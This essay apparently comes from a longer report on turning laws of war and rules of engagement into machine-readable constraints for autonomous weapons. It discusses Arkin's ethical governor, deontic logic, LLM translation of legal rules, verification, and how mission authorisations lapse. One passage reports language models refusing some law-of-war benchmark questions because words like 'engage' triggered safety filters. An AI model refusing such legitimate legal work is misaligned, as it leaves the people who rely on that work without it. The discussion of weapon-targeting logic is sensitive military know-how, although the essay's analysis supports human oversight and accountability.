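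Air-defence units already have defaults for cases of doubt. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at any aircraft it hasn't identified as friendly, while under "weapons tight" it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Whoever writes an autonomous weapon's rules has to choose a similar default for every source of doubt, including a failed sensor or a lost radio link. The Sanremo principle that anything unmentioned is unauthorised is a good starting point.

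### What the author is responsible for

Arkin and colleagues require whoever adds a constraint to take responsibility for its wording and ethical appropriateness before anyone uses it in the field. This responsibility includes making sure the rule is lawful and answers the questions in the table. The officer who drafts the rule should also explain its purpose, so that the engineer can recognise when the code does something she didn't intend. Whether a careless author could face prosecution is a separate legal question.

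An officer's duty continues after she signs the rules. Cole and colleagues want commanders to review the rules continually as the threat and the mission change, and they rely on confused commanders to ask for clarification. A weapon that misapplies a rule will not alert anyone, so the officer needs test results and records of its actions to discover the mistake. She can also limit how long a rule stays valid without a check. If the officer in the valley mission had required a map no more than a week old, the rule could have stopped the weapon from firing near a clinic that opened in May, provided that someone had added the clinic to the new map.

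### Why permission is not enough

Arkin and colleagues require an obligating constraint for every attack because they want a positive order behind each use of force, though they admit that a weapon could conceivably operate on permission alone. Before the mission, the operator must inspect each obligation and the accompanying explanation of why the attack is militarily necessary, how the weapon will recognise the target and how it will keep its response proportionate.

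If a weapon may attack any military vehicle that the rules don't protect, and it destroys an army water tanker, the drafter can say he never ordered an attack on water tankers and only failed to forbid one. In the Arkin design, the weapon may attack the tanker only if an order covers it, and an investigator can then find out who wrote that order and who accepted it. Accidentally leaving out an obligation also leads to a missed target rather than the death that a missing prohibition can cause.

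The advantage shrinks as the orders get broader. "Attack every military vehicle in the province" is an obligation, but an investigator would learn almost as little from it as from a general permission. The requirement to name target classes and areas helps, though Arkin and colleagues don't say how narrow these have to be.

Obligation also removes the freedom to spare a lawful target. A soldier may decide not to shoot an enemy who is washing in a river, or may let one lorry pass because a convoy is behind it. The weapon has to fire when an obligation applies and nothing forbids the attack, unless the operator stops it. An author who wants it to hold fire in such cases has to foresee them and write exceptions. She therefore takes on some responsibility for deaths that a soldier on the spot might have chosen to avoid. A real benefit is that the weapon also lacks a vengeful soldier's freedom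 to shoot at something simply because no rule protects it.

These obligations don't fit easily into ordinary rules of engagement. According to Cole and colleagues, commanders assign missions and tasks through operation orders, not rules of engagement. An army that adopted the Arkin design would probably have its planners write the obligations while its lawyers concentrated on the prohibitions, and both groups should then sign. Countries also differ on whether rules of engagement are commands or only guidance. A weapon's software would enforce every encoded line in the same way, so the drafters would have to remove anything they meant only as advice.

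### Using rules of engagement to regulate military AI

In 2018 Britain submitted a paper to the Geneva talks on how people control weapons throughout their development and use, the trade publication C4ISRNET reported. Britain pointed out that people set the firing parameters for guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, even though the guns react too fast for anyone to direct each shot. It wanted any new weapon to let its operators comply with rules of engagement set by humans. C4ISRNET's reporter called this almost a "human-in-the-code" model, in which people control the machine through its design and programming. The people who write the rules control the weapon in this sense, but they do so before anyone knows what situations it will face.

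Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes that armies use rules of engagement to regulate military AI more generally. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that the rules could list the zones and tasks for which operators may use an AI system, and state whether a person must direct it or only supervise it. They could also set time checks, require the system to flag unexpected events, and specify when operators should refer a decision to a superior. If an algorithm developed new features, the rules could call for a new legal review.

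Armies already know how to write and enforce rules of engagement, and they can tailor them to a mission in a way that no treaty could. They also don't have to wait for the Geneva talks to produce an agreement.

One serious disadvantage is that outsiders usually can't check what limits an army has set, because almost everyone who reviewed the Sanremo drafts believed that real rules of engagement must be classified. Another is that the rules are national. Cole and colleagues expect coalition members to follow their own law and policy, so two allies could send the same model of drone into the same valley under different limits.

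Vestner counts the flexibility of rules of engagement as a strength, because commanders can adapt them as events change. For a programmed weapon, every change requires new code and new tests. If headquarters revises the rules each day, engineers will be under pressure to skip some testing. Headquarters can also use the same procedure to relax a limit that has become inconvenient.

Vestner presents rules of engagement as a way to carry out laws and policies made at a higher level. His proposal is sensible for that purpose but much weaker as a substitute for those laws. Without a treaty, a government that wanted looser limits could often write them lawfully and keep them secret.

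## Turning legal and military rules into machine-readable constraints

Once an officer has signed a rule, an engineer has to express it as conditions that software can test. Arkin and colleagues ask for "diligent translation by a second party" but don't explain what diligence involves. For the valley mission, the engineer turned a sentence about medical buildings into a map entry and a distance. Most rules require more decisions than that, many of them legal.

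### The constraint record

In the 2009 prototype of the ethical governor, which ran only in simulation, each constraint is a record with seven fields. The right-hand column shows the prototype's rule on cultural property.

| Field | What it holds | Cultural-property rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the weapon checks the rule on this mission | Active |
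| Brief description | A short name | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The law or order in words | Nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | A category, such as discrimination or proportionality, that sets the order of checking | None shown |
| Logical form | The conditions under which the rule applies | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

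The governor uses the type, active flag, classification and logical form. The origin and the two descriptions are for people. Before a mission, the operator reads a plain-text description and ticks a box to accept the rule. Only the translator vouches that the description matches the logical form. No software compares them, so an operator can accept a correct description while the weapon follows an incorrect formula.

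The active flag lets an army keep a rule on file and use it only on some missions. The design also uses the flag to record an operator's override. The governor ignores inactive rules, so a prohibition that someone switched off for an exercise and forgot to restore no longer restricts the weapon.

### Long-term and short-term memory

The prototype keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that apply on every mission, which come from the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement. Short-term memory holds the rules for one mission, including all the obligations. This separation keeps an order to attack radars in June from remaining in the weapon's permanent rules and causing an attack in September.

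Two authorised people must separately approve any change to long-term memory, a requirement called two-key permission. The laws of war seldom change, and an error in encoding them would affect every later mission. Operators also learn the long-term rules in training and don't review them all before each launch. The responsibility advisor shows them only the prohibitions that have changed since they trained. The design doesn't say who should hold the two keys. A military lawyer and an engineer would be a sensible pair, because each could catch mistakes the other would miss.

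Requiring two keys to change a rule prevents one person from deleting the hospital rule the night before a mission. It is less useful if both keyholders have misread the law, and it slows the correction of mistakes. The keys also protect only the formula. The formula for cultural property contains no list of landmarks and no distance, so the software and map data that determine whether a target is "within proximity" have to supply them. Anyone who deletes a mosque from the map changes what the rule protects without needing either key. The clinic in the valley was missing from the map in this way, although the rule about clinics was correct.

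### From a treaty to a line of logic

The 1907 Hague Regulations require attackers to spare, as far as possible, historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, provided nobody is using them for military purposes. The 1954 Hague Convention prohibits acts of hostility against cultural property but lets a state waive that duty where military necessity imperatively requires it. The prototype reduces these rules to "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both conditions are true, the weapon may not fire. The translator made at least five decisions in turning the law into this rule.

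The treaties don't use the term "landmark." In one of the prototype's simulated missions, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral, and the software treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, although a cemetery isn't a building and doesn't appear in the rule's list. That choice is defensible because the scenario re-enacts a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. But someone also has to decide whether a ruined chapel, a statue or a warehouse full of museum pieces counts as a landmark, and the weapon will protect only what that person included.

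The record does not specify what distance from the cemetery counts as near. In another simulated mission, the governor allowed an attack on a convoy close to a hospital after finding a place to drop the bomb where the blast would not damage the building. It therefore protected the cemetery based on where the target was, and the hospital based on where the damage would reach. A fixed distance is easier to explain to an operator, but no single distance suits every weapon. In the prototype's hypothetical figures, a chain gun damages structures within half a foot of the impact and a 500-pound bomb within 500 feet.

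The treaties prohibit attacks on the building, but the formula also prohibits attacks near it, so a tank parked beside the building is protected too. The laws of war sometimes allow an attacker to destroy that tank. An army can be stricter than the law, but it should record the extra margin as a rule of engagement. The prototype lists the rule's origin as "Laws of war", which could lead an operator to believe that the law forbids an attack it allows.

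The formula drops both exceptions, for military use and for military necessity. If enemy troops fire from a church tower, the law may permit an attack on the tower, but this weapon will never make one. Restoring the exceptions would be hard, because the weapon would have to recognise that people were using the church for military purposes, and a waiver for military necessity is a decision for a commander. Leaving them out was probably right for a machine, as long as the record mentions the omission so that troops under fire from the tower know this weapon can't help them.

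In the formula, "TargetDiscriminated" means that the weapon has identified its target with enough confidence. If it hasn't, the formula is false and the prohibition doesn't apply, even right next to a mosque. This does no harm in the prototype, because an earlier check blocks attacks on unidentified targets. But if an engineer copied the formula into a weapon without that check, the rule would not protect mosques when the weapon hadn't confidently identified its target.

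### A plausible mistranslation

Suppose another engineer wants to replace the list of landmarks with the recorded purpose of each building. Her instructions are to protect buildings dedicated to religion, art and science, so she writes:

`NearBuilding AND Religious AND Artistic AND Scientific`

In the English sentence, "and" joins three kinds of building, each of which deserves protection. In her formula a building must have all three purposes at once. When an enemy lorry parks beside a mosque, "Religious" is true but "Artistic" and "Scientific" are false, so the prohibition doesn't apply. If the mission's orders cover enemy lorries, the weapon may attack. She needed to write:

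`NearBuilding AND (Religious OR Artistic OR Scientific)`

The faulty program runs without an error message, and the operator's screen still shows the correct English sentence. The same mistake in an obligating constraint would stop the weapon from firing, because a weapon ordered to attack "radars and launchers" would look for an object that was both. Its owners would soon notice that it wasn't firing, but they might not discover the mistake in the prohibition until the weapon had hit a mosque.

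### When two rules conflict

Suppose the orders require the weapon to attack enemy convoys in a certain zone, but a prohibition protects landmarks, and a convoy stops beside a mosque. What the weapon does then depends on the kind of logic the translator uses.

The prototype uses propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as AND, OR, NOT and IF but has no symbol for "must". A translator could write "if there is a convoy in the zone, attack" and "if the target is near a landmark, do not attack". At the mosque, these rules produce both "attack" and "do not attack", which is a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The prototype avoids this by labelling each rule as a prohibition or an obligation and checking the prohibitions first. The order of the program's steps gives prohibitions priority, so a lawyer who read only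 the constraints would not see that priority.

Deontic logic adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. *PolicyKG* (2026), which describes a system for translating institutional policies into machine-readable form, sets out the standard version. Forbidding an act is the same as requiring that it not happen, and anything obligatory is also permitted:

- F(attack) is equivalent to O(not attack)
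- O(attack) implies P(attack)

This logic can describe a violation, because "the weapon ought not to attack" and "the weapon attacks" can both be true. That is useful to an investigator, but the logic can't settle the conflict at the mosque. The order makes the attack obligatory and therefore permitted, while the prohibition makes it forbidden, and in the standard version an act can't be both permitted and forbidden. Arkin's design rejects the second principle in practice, since an order to attack gives the weapon no permission when a prohibition applies.

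Defeasible deontic logic is built for rules with exceptions. Each rule holds unless a stronger rule beats it, and the translator states which rules are stronger:

- r1: convoy in zone ⇒ O(attack)
- r2: target near landmark ⇒ F(attack)
- r2 > r1

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software first looks for a rule that supports a conclusion and whose conditions are met. It must then show that every rule supporting the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. At the mosque, the prohibition wins. If the translator forgot the third line, neither rule would win, and a weapon that needs a positive order to fire would not fire. Someone could also add a rule that outranks r2 and permits attacks near a church that enemy troops are firing from, without rewriting r2.

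The same logic can express a fallback duty, which takes effect when a robot has failed to meet an earlier one. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which uses the logic to encode laws for robots, includes an operator for such duties. An army could use it to specify that a weapon must not damage a clinic and must report the damage immediately if it does.

Defeasible logic is probably the best of these tools for military rules, because most of those rules have exceptions and a lawyer can read the ranking that decides which rule prevails. But someone still has to choose the ranking, and an engineer who typed "r1 > r2" would have put the order to attack above the protection of the mosque.

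### Language models as translators

Grosof (2024) estimated in *Human-AI Communication for Deontic Reasoning Devops (CODORD)* that translating one rule by hand and fully debugging it costs roughly $100 to $10,000 and takes days to months. The CODORD programme, which Grosof ran at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to automate this work. On its *Disruption Opportunity* page, DARPA suggests that the results could help autonomous systems apply rules of engagement accurately. The plan was for language models to translate English into logic and for conventional software that can show its steps to do the reasoning. By the end of two years, the automated method was supposed to be at least as accurate as experts working by hand while taking no more than twice as much labour.

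Most of the published tests use civilian rules. Horner and colleagues gave language models the complaint-handling sections of an Australian telecommunications code and compared their output with 52 rules written by experts. The best all-round setup, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, produced 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. The other nine had no match, and the model missed 16 of the experts' rules. The models correctly labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition in this comparison. They more often got the conditions wrong by adding too many, leaving some out, or making the mistake that exposed the mosque, joining conditions with "and" instead of "or".

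These figures probably overstate the errors, because the scoring counted a valid rule as wrong if the experts had left it out. Experts also disagree. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Their rules matched in meaning only about 3 per cent of the time. When the coders first agreed on a set of terms, the figure rose to between 26 and 53 per cent. An army could do the same with little extra work by having the officer and the engineer agree on a glossary before anyone writes code.

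Two of the papers on DARPA's list test whether models reach the right answer in particular cases. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models had to turn statutes and the facts of a case into programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. On 35 hard tax problems, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 44.4 per cent right, with a wide margin of error. Many of the programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. For a weapon's owner, that is worse than a crash, because an engineer can at least see from a crash that something needs fixing.

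A model's setup can matter as much as the model itself. In a follow-up paper, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search the statute and run calculations instead of giving them the whole text at once. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off, rose from 30 to 60 per cent on the hard tax problems, while the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 per cent. An army would therefore have to test the complete setup it planned to use. All these models are now fairly old, and current ones would probably do better.

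Public work on military rules consists mostly of designs and tests of what language models know. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out the legal tests and variables that a hypothetical targeting system would need. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models' average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent.

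Those scores are high, but the task is much easier than translation. In one question, an attack is likely to kill 15 civilians, and the model must choose which of three constraints applies. The correct option restates the rule of proportionality. A model can choose it without being able to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive, or to write conditions that a machine could use to decide. Johns and colleagues also found that a few models refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. If a model refused similarly during translation, the constraint set could lack a rule.

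### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the code matches its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. Validation checks that the specification matches the law and the officer's intention. Arkin and colleagues want both done before anyone uses a constraint in the field. They caution that their own constraints are a proof of concept and don't fully capture what a battlefield requires.

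Engineers can verify a small set of rules very thoroughly. A formula with four true-or-false conditions has 16 possible combinations, and even 20 conditions produce only about a million, which a computer can check quickly. For larger systems, researchers have developed mathematical methods of verifying ethical governors, as *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes. But suppose the engineer who confused "and" with "or" made the mistake in the specification and then coded it faithfully. A tester might try these cases, each with an enemy lorry parked beside the building:

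| Building | What the law's author wanted | What the specification requires | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | Prohibit the attack | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| Art museum | Prohibit the attack | No prohibition | No prohibition |
| University with a chapel and a gallery | Prohibit the attack | Prohibit the attack | Prohibit the attack |
| Warehouse | No prohibition | No prohibition | No prohibition |

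The code passes verification in all four cases because its behaviour matches the specification, but in two of them the specification fails validation. More verification wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the specification that the tester checks the code against.

To validate the rule, the army needs someone who knows the law and didn't write the specification. A good method would be to have a military lawyer write down the right result for each of a set of scenarios before anyone runs the code on them. The scenarios should include hard cases, such as a church with a sniper in the tower or a target one metre outside the protected distance. The lawyer should also see the list of landmarks and the age of the map, because a correct formula gives the wrong result when its inputs are wrong.

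Validation can't be as complete as verification, because people disagree about the law. The 3 per cent agreement among the copyright coders suggests that a second lawyer might well reject what the first one approved. Nasu (2025) argues that people who apply the laws of war during operations reason differently from people who review those operations afterwards. An operational lawyer's approval therefore doesn't guarantee that a court would read the rule the same way.

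Some legal standards also cannot be specified exactly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of how language models choose targets, sets thresholds for acceptable civilian harm using an American military measure called the non-combatant casualty value. Software can apply a numerical limit correctly and still approve an unlawful attack, because proportionality has no fixed numerical threshold.

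The translator can't settle these disputes alone, but can make them visible by writing down every choice the original sentence left open and sending the legal ones back to the officer who signed it. The translator should also keep the description and the formula consistent, and state which data the rule depends on and when those data expire. If a language model drafts the code, the engineer who signs it has the same duties and shouldn't rely on that model to check the draft. An engineer who can't get an answer about what "near" means should refuse to sign.

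### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

The US Navy has long used a simpler kind of machine-readable rule. Aegis, the air-defence system on its cruisers and destroyers, follows if-then "doctrine statements" that crews set up in advance. A hypothetical statement might have the system alert the crew if an unidentified object is flying towards the ship below a certain height and above a certain speed. Another might have the system engage such an object automatically.

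According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019), a doctrine review board on each ship prepares the settings for automated and semi-automated behaviour before every deployment. The board's officers and senior enlisted sailors review all aspects of the coming mission, then assemble "packages" of behaviour that the captain can activate.

Translating rules into machine-readable conditions is easier for these sailors than for Arkin's engineer. They know the mission, and their conditions are mostly things a radar can measure, such as speed and height, whereas no sensor directly measures whether a building is cultural property. But the measurements still substitute for a judgement about whether an aircraft is hostile, and a friendly or civilian aircraft could meet the same conditions. Unlike in Arkin's arrangement, one board both reviews the mission and prepares the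 packages. Its members can correct one another, but they may share a mistaken assumption that an outsider would question.

Activating a package is like setting the active flag in Arkin's record, except that the captain switches on a whole group of rules at once. The captain therefore needs to understand what the package will do, rather than trust it because the board approved it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* lists trust in the system as a contributing factor in friendly-fire losses caused by Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq. A package the board wrote for a missile attack in open water could be dangerous if the captain left it running near a busy civilian air route.

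## Authorising a mission

Someone still has to decide to use the weapon, however carefully its rules were written and encoded. A commander approves a mission for a particular place and time, and an operator accepts the rules that the weapon will follow there. In Arkin's design, both decisions are part of command authorisation, and both come before the weapon has found a target.

Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain how American commanders decide whether to authorise an attack. Both are officers who have taught international law at the US Naval War College. The commander's staff first confirm that the proposed targets are lawful, then compare the available weapons and estimate how much each would harm civilians. The commander then approves, changes or rejects the attack, but may approve it only if reasonably convinced, in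 good faith, that the civilian harm won't be excessive.

This method works best when the staff already know the target. If the weapon searches for its own target, they can only make an estimate for each type of target it may attack and each place it may find one. The commander's judgement is therefore less certain and depends heavily on his assumptions about the area.

### The responsibility advisor's five steps

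Arkin and colleagues built a partial version of the responsibility advisor into MissionLab, their software for planning robot missions. The operator has to complete five steps before the mission can begin.

The operator first enters his name, military identity number and the date of his latest training, and a server checks them. He then picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. Before deciding, he can compare the missions, read their histories and rehearse one in simulation.

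In the third step, the advisor shows him the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time, and he clicks a box to confirm that he is familiar with each. After each one, he gets news reports about relevant incidents, with a summary, the laws that applied and a relevance rating. In the fourth step, he goes through any prohibitions that have changed since his training, in the same way. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility for the mission, and the software passes the rules to the ethical governor.

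| Step | What it can record | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and training | Someone entered the details of a trained and authorised person | That this person is at the keyboard and remembers the training |
| Choice of mission | Which approved mission the operator chose | That the approval still fits the situation on the ground |
| Obligations | He clicked the box for each one | That he read it and could predict what the weapon would do |
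| Changed prohibitions | He clicked the box for each one | That he remembers the prohibitions that haven't changed |
| Typed name | Who accepted the mission | That he felt free to refuse it |

Unlike the prototype, the full design would also show the operator what expert ethicists had concluded about similar past missions, and he would have to confirm that he had considered their opinions. This could help an operator who has doubts about a mission but can't say exactly why. It could also mislead him if a past mission seems similar but took place somewhere with far fewer civilians.

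A more serious weakness is that all five steps are for the operator. Arkin and colleagues want commanders to accept responsibility explicitly too, but in the prototype they assume that the commander has screened the missions on the list. An investigator could learn which boxes the operator ticked, but almost nothing about why the commander thought the mission was lawful. The commander's reasons matter more, because he usually has better intelligence and the authority to change the plan. He should at least sign a statement of how many civilians he expects in the area and how old that information is.

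### Attack areas, known targets and command by negation

Arkin and colleagues compare their procedure with three ways of keeping people accountable for armed drones, taken from a 2003 article by J. Klein. In the first, a commander marks out a "kill box", an area in which the drone may release its weapons once it has identified a target and obtained authority to fire. In the second, people locate and identify the target before the drone arrives, then send it the location and clearance to fire. In the third, called command by negation, the drone handles targeting and attacks while a person watches and can override it.

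Responsibility is easiest to trace when people have identified the target in advance, because an investigator can ask them what they saw. But identifying the target in advance doesn't work well against a missile launcher that moves every half-hour. A kill box lets a drone search a set area for the launcher, though the person who draws the box knows less about what the drone will hit.

Command by negation leaves the weakest record. The attack goes ahead unless the overseer stops it, so if he does nothing, an investigator can't easily tell whether he agreed with it, didn't understand it or didn't notice it.

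Arkin's design borrows from all three. People fix the attack areas and the types of target before the mission, the weapon confirms each target it finds, and the operator can stop an attack. The main difference from Klein's kill box is that the weapon's own software gives permission to fire. Nobody has to approve the attack at that point, so the authorisation before launch matters much more.

After the 1991 Gulf War, engineers developed a small missile called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, says it could fly 70 miles, search a kill box of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried about mistaken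 attacks, especially if the missile searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

### Whether operators take in what they accept

Arkin and colleagues tested whether the advisor would inform a user of all the mission's obligations and prohibitions. An experimenter played a naive user who logs on and tries to carry out a mission.

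They tested the advisor on two missions. The first was based on the 2006 Taliban funeral that the American military declined to bomb. The advisor correctly showed that the user was obliged to fire on the fighters but forbidden to fire at targets near cultural property. The second was based on a video of an Apache helicopter attacking three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and someone then instructed the pilot to kill the wounded man. For this mission, the advisor correctly showed the user's obligations concerning prisoners of war.

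This shows that the software could find and display the right text, but not whether a real operator would read it, understand it or act differently because of it. Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments were under way to compare how well advised and unadvised users followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

Arkin's team does not appear to have published the results. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (September 2009), Arkin told the US Army that the project had met all its goals and that his team had built and demonstrated the advisor. The papers he listed don't include a study of users' decisions, and his Mobile Robot Lab's project page doesn't appear to list one either. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that researchers hand in a project like this and get "little or no feedback". His team's expectation that the advisor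 would make people decide more carefully therefore remains untested.

Alan Wagner, one of the advisor's designers, later worked with Holbrook, Holman and colleagues on *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They ran two experiments in which people had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot. They found evidence that people trusted the advice too much, and it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. This is worrying for a procedure that ends with the computer informing the operator that he has authorisation. But advice about a single target is different from a list of rules, and, as Resnick Samotin (2026) points out, there is still little evidence on how militaries interact with AI.

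A closer comparison is the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments to accept or refuse if she later becomes unable to choose. Like an operator before a mission, she must approve or forbid actions in circumstances she can only imagine. Devitt (2023) reports in *Meaningful Human Command* that these directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that a large body of evidence does not link them to better results on the things that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the possibilities are very hard to discuss in enough depth beforehand. The law gives more weight to a directive when the patient was well informed and had repeated conversations with medical experts. Devitt also warns against making decisions through "a box ticking ritual".

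The advisor seems quite vulnerable to this. An operator who has clicked through the same twenty obligations every night for a month probably isn't reading them. An army could test this by putting a mistake in one of the obligations, such as a boundary that includes a neighbouring town, and counting how many operators notice. It could also replace some of the boxes with questions that are harder to answer without thinking, such as asking the operator to mark on a map where the weapon may attack.

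### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, nevertheless thinks armies can learn from medical advance directives. A patient may change her mind, but a machine can't back out of what its commander agreed to, and people can limit it to functions they can plan for. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while nobody is in contact with it.

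The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, experienced operators and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would simulate many possible missions, slowing the simulation for machines that act too fast for people to follow and speeding it up for those that do almost nothing for days. Devitt lists nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country. The examples here apply them to the aircraft in the valley.

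| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | The aircraft's range, speed, sensors and known weaknesses |
| Operating conditions | The terrain and weather in which it works reliably |
| Authorised missions and limits | Attacks on transmitting air-defence radars in the valley between four and six |
| Law and other governing rules | The laws of war and the rules of engagement |
| The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | He would rather lose the aircraft than hit a farm lorry |
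| Lines of responsibility | What the manufacturer answers for, what the commander authorised, and when troops nearby should intervene |
| Safety procedures | What the ground crew do if a missile fails to release |
| Damaged machines | Who recovers the aircraft if it crashes |
| Records | What it stores about itself and its surroundings for a later review |

The fifth item is particularly useful because it would give investigators the commander's reasoning, which Arkin's prototype doesn't collect. The sixth would make it harder for a commander and a manufacturer to blame each other after an accident.

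| | Responsibility advisor | Advance control directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The operator, for a mission that a commander has already approved | The commander who prepared it, while more senior commanders accept ultimate responsibility |
| What the signer knows | The text of the obligations and of any changed prohibitions, with background reading | How the system behaved in many simulated missions |
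| How long it lasts | No stated limit | A specified period without human contact |
| What happens if conditions change | The operator can intervene | The machine compares what it senses with the conditions described in the directive |

Devitt's signer would understand the weapon much better. But the preparation takes a long time, and Devitt expects armies to build a library of earlier documents to save work. Busy staff might then copy an old directive without checking whether its assumptions still hold. The advisor's advantage is that it shows the operator the current rules just before launch. An army could sensibly use both, with the commander signing a directive and the operator reviewing whatever has changed since.

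Neither procedure deals fully with changes after launch. Devitt wants the machine to identify any difference from the information in the directive, but doesn't settle how large a difference should make it stop. The nine items don't include an expiry date or a list of events that would cancel the directive, though the commander could put both under the mission's limits. In the chapter, Devitt describes a method for developing such documents but doesn't report a trial of one.

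More recent work would give commanders some evidence of how a weapon behaves as conditions change. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon's performance. A score of zero would mean that the planned use is illegal, and a score of one that it just meets the law, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers would show how far the weapon exceeds that standard, and letters would mark extra ethical abilities, such as deliberately reducing civilian harm below the legal limit. The method is still under development. A commander would also need to see the individual results, since a good overall score could hide a variant in which people walk into the area and the weapon fires anyway.

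### When civilians arrive after the approval

Suppose the commander sends the aircraft back to the valley on 16 June, again between four and six in the morning. He approves the mission at nine the previous evening, when surveillance drone footage shows two or three vehicles an hour on the road. His staff think an attack on a radar beside the road would probably harm no civilians, and he judges such an attack proportionate. At 03:40 the operator ticks the boxes, types his name and launches.

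At 04:10 shelling begins in the next valley, and about 200 people set off down the road in cars and on tractors. Soldiers at an observation post see them at 04:20 and tell their own battalion. At 04:40 the aircraft detects a radar transmitting 40 metres from the road, where part of the column has stopped. The mission's order covers the radar, and there is no medical building within 300 metres. The governor estimates civilian harm before an attack, but it can count only the people its sensors detect, and a family on a tractor under trees is easy to miss in the dark.

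The commander's approval was reasonable when he gave it, and nobody has withdrawn it, but he approved attacks beside an almost empty road. According to Cherry and Johnson, his approval remains valid only if the attack stays proportionate until it happens. The law requires him to suspend or cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. At 04:40 the danger is apparent only to the soldiers at the observation post, who don't know about the mission.

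The commander could have prevented this the previous evening by stating in his approval that it would lapse if more than ten civilian vehicles were on the road at once. He could then have made the duty officer in his operations room responsible for watching the traffic, and told the observation posts to report it to her. She would have heard of the column at about 04:22 and told the operator to hold fire.

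The commander would then have to decide again. He might wait for the column to pass, call off the mission, or allow attacks only on radars more than 500 metres from the road. The last option needs a new prohibition, which the staff officer has to write, the engineer has to encode and test, and the operator has to accept. They are unlikely to finish that before six, so he should probably wait.

### How an authorisation should end

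Arkin's governor allows an authorisation to end. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a version that considers attacks only while the weapon has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. If any of these conditions stops being true, the attacks stop. But the procedure doesn't assign anyone to check the conditions during the mission, so in the valley all three would still have been set to "true" at 04:40.

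The same design automatically restricts the weapon's attacks based on a number the researchers call guilt. This number rises when an attack does more damage than the software predicted, or when people criticise what the weapon did. As it rises, the software switches off the most destructive weapons first, and at a set maximum it blocks all further attacks until a review after the mission.

In one simulation, with the maximum set at 100, a bomb killed two civilians and badly damaged a building after the software had predicted no harm to either. The software calculated:

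0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The 2 is the number of civilians killed. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for civilian deaths and building damage beyond what the target's importance justified. The researchers chose these figures arbitrarily for the demonstration. The 0.75 is the multiplier for a mission of medium importance. A more important mission would have a lower multiplier, so the same mistake would add less guilt. That is a poor choice for a safety limit, because a wrong prediction is a reason to doubt the next one, however important the mission.

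The cut-off also depends on someone discovering the harm. In the simulation, troops on the ground found the two dead civilians. If nobody reports the deaths until the mission is over, the weapon can keep attacking using the same bad estimate.

An authorisation should also end when events make harm more likely, before any harm has occurred. Cherry and Johnson place the continuing duty of care on the commander, though his subordinates can help carry it out. Since he can't watch everything himself, he needs to decide before launch who will watch for each kind of change.

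| What changes | Who or what must detect it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The time runs out, or the weapon leaves its area | The weapon's clock and navigation system | Attacks stop automatically |
| More civilians arrive than the commander assumed | The duty officer, from outside reports, and the operator, from the video | The operator holds fire until the commander makes a new estimate |
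| The attack no longer has a military purpose, for example after a ceasefire | The commander's headquarters | The commander cancels the mission |
| Someone corrects the map or a rule | The officer who approves the correction | The operator holds fire until the weapon has the new version |
| A sensor fails, or the weapon does something unexpected | The weapon's self-tests and the operator | The operator stops attacks, and engineers look for the cause |
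| A new commander or operator takes over | The person taking over | Attacks wait until that person has accepted the mission |

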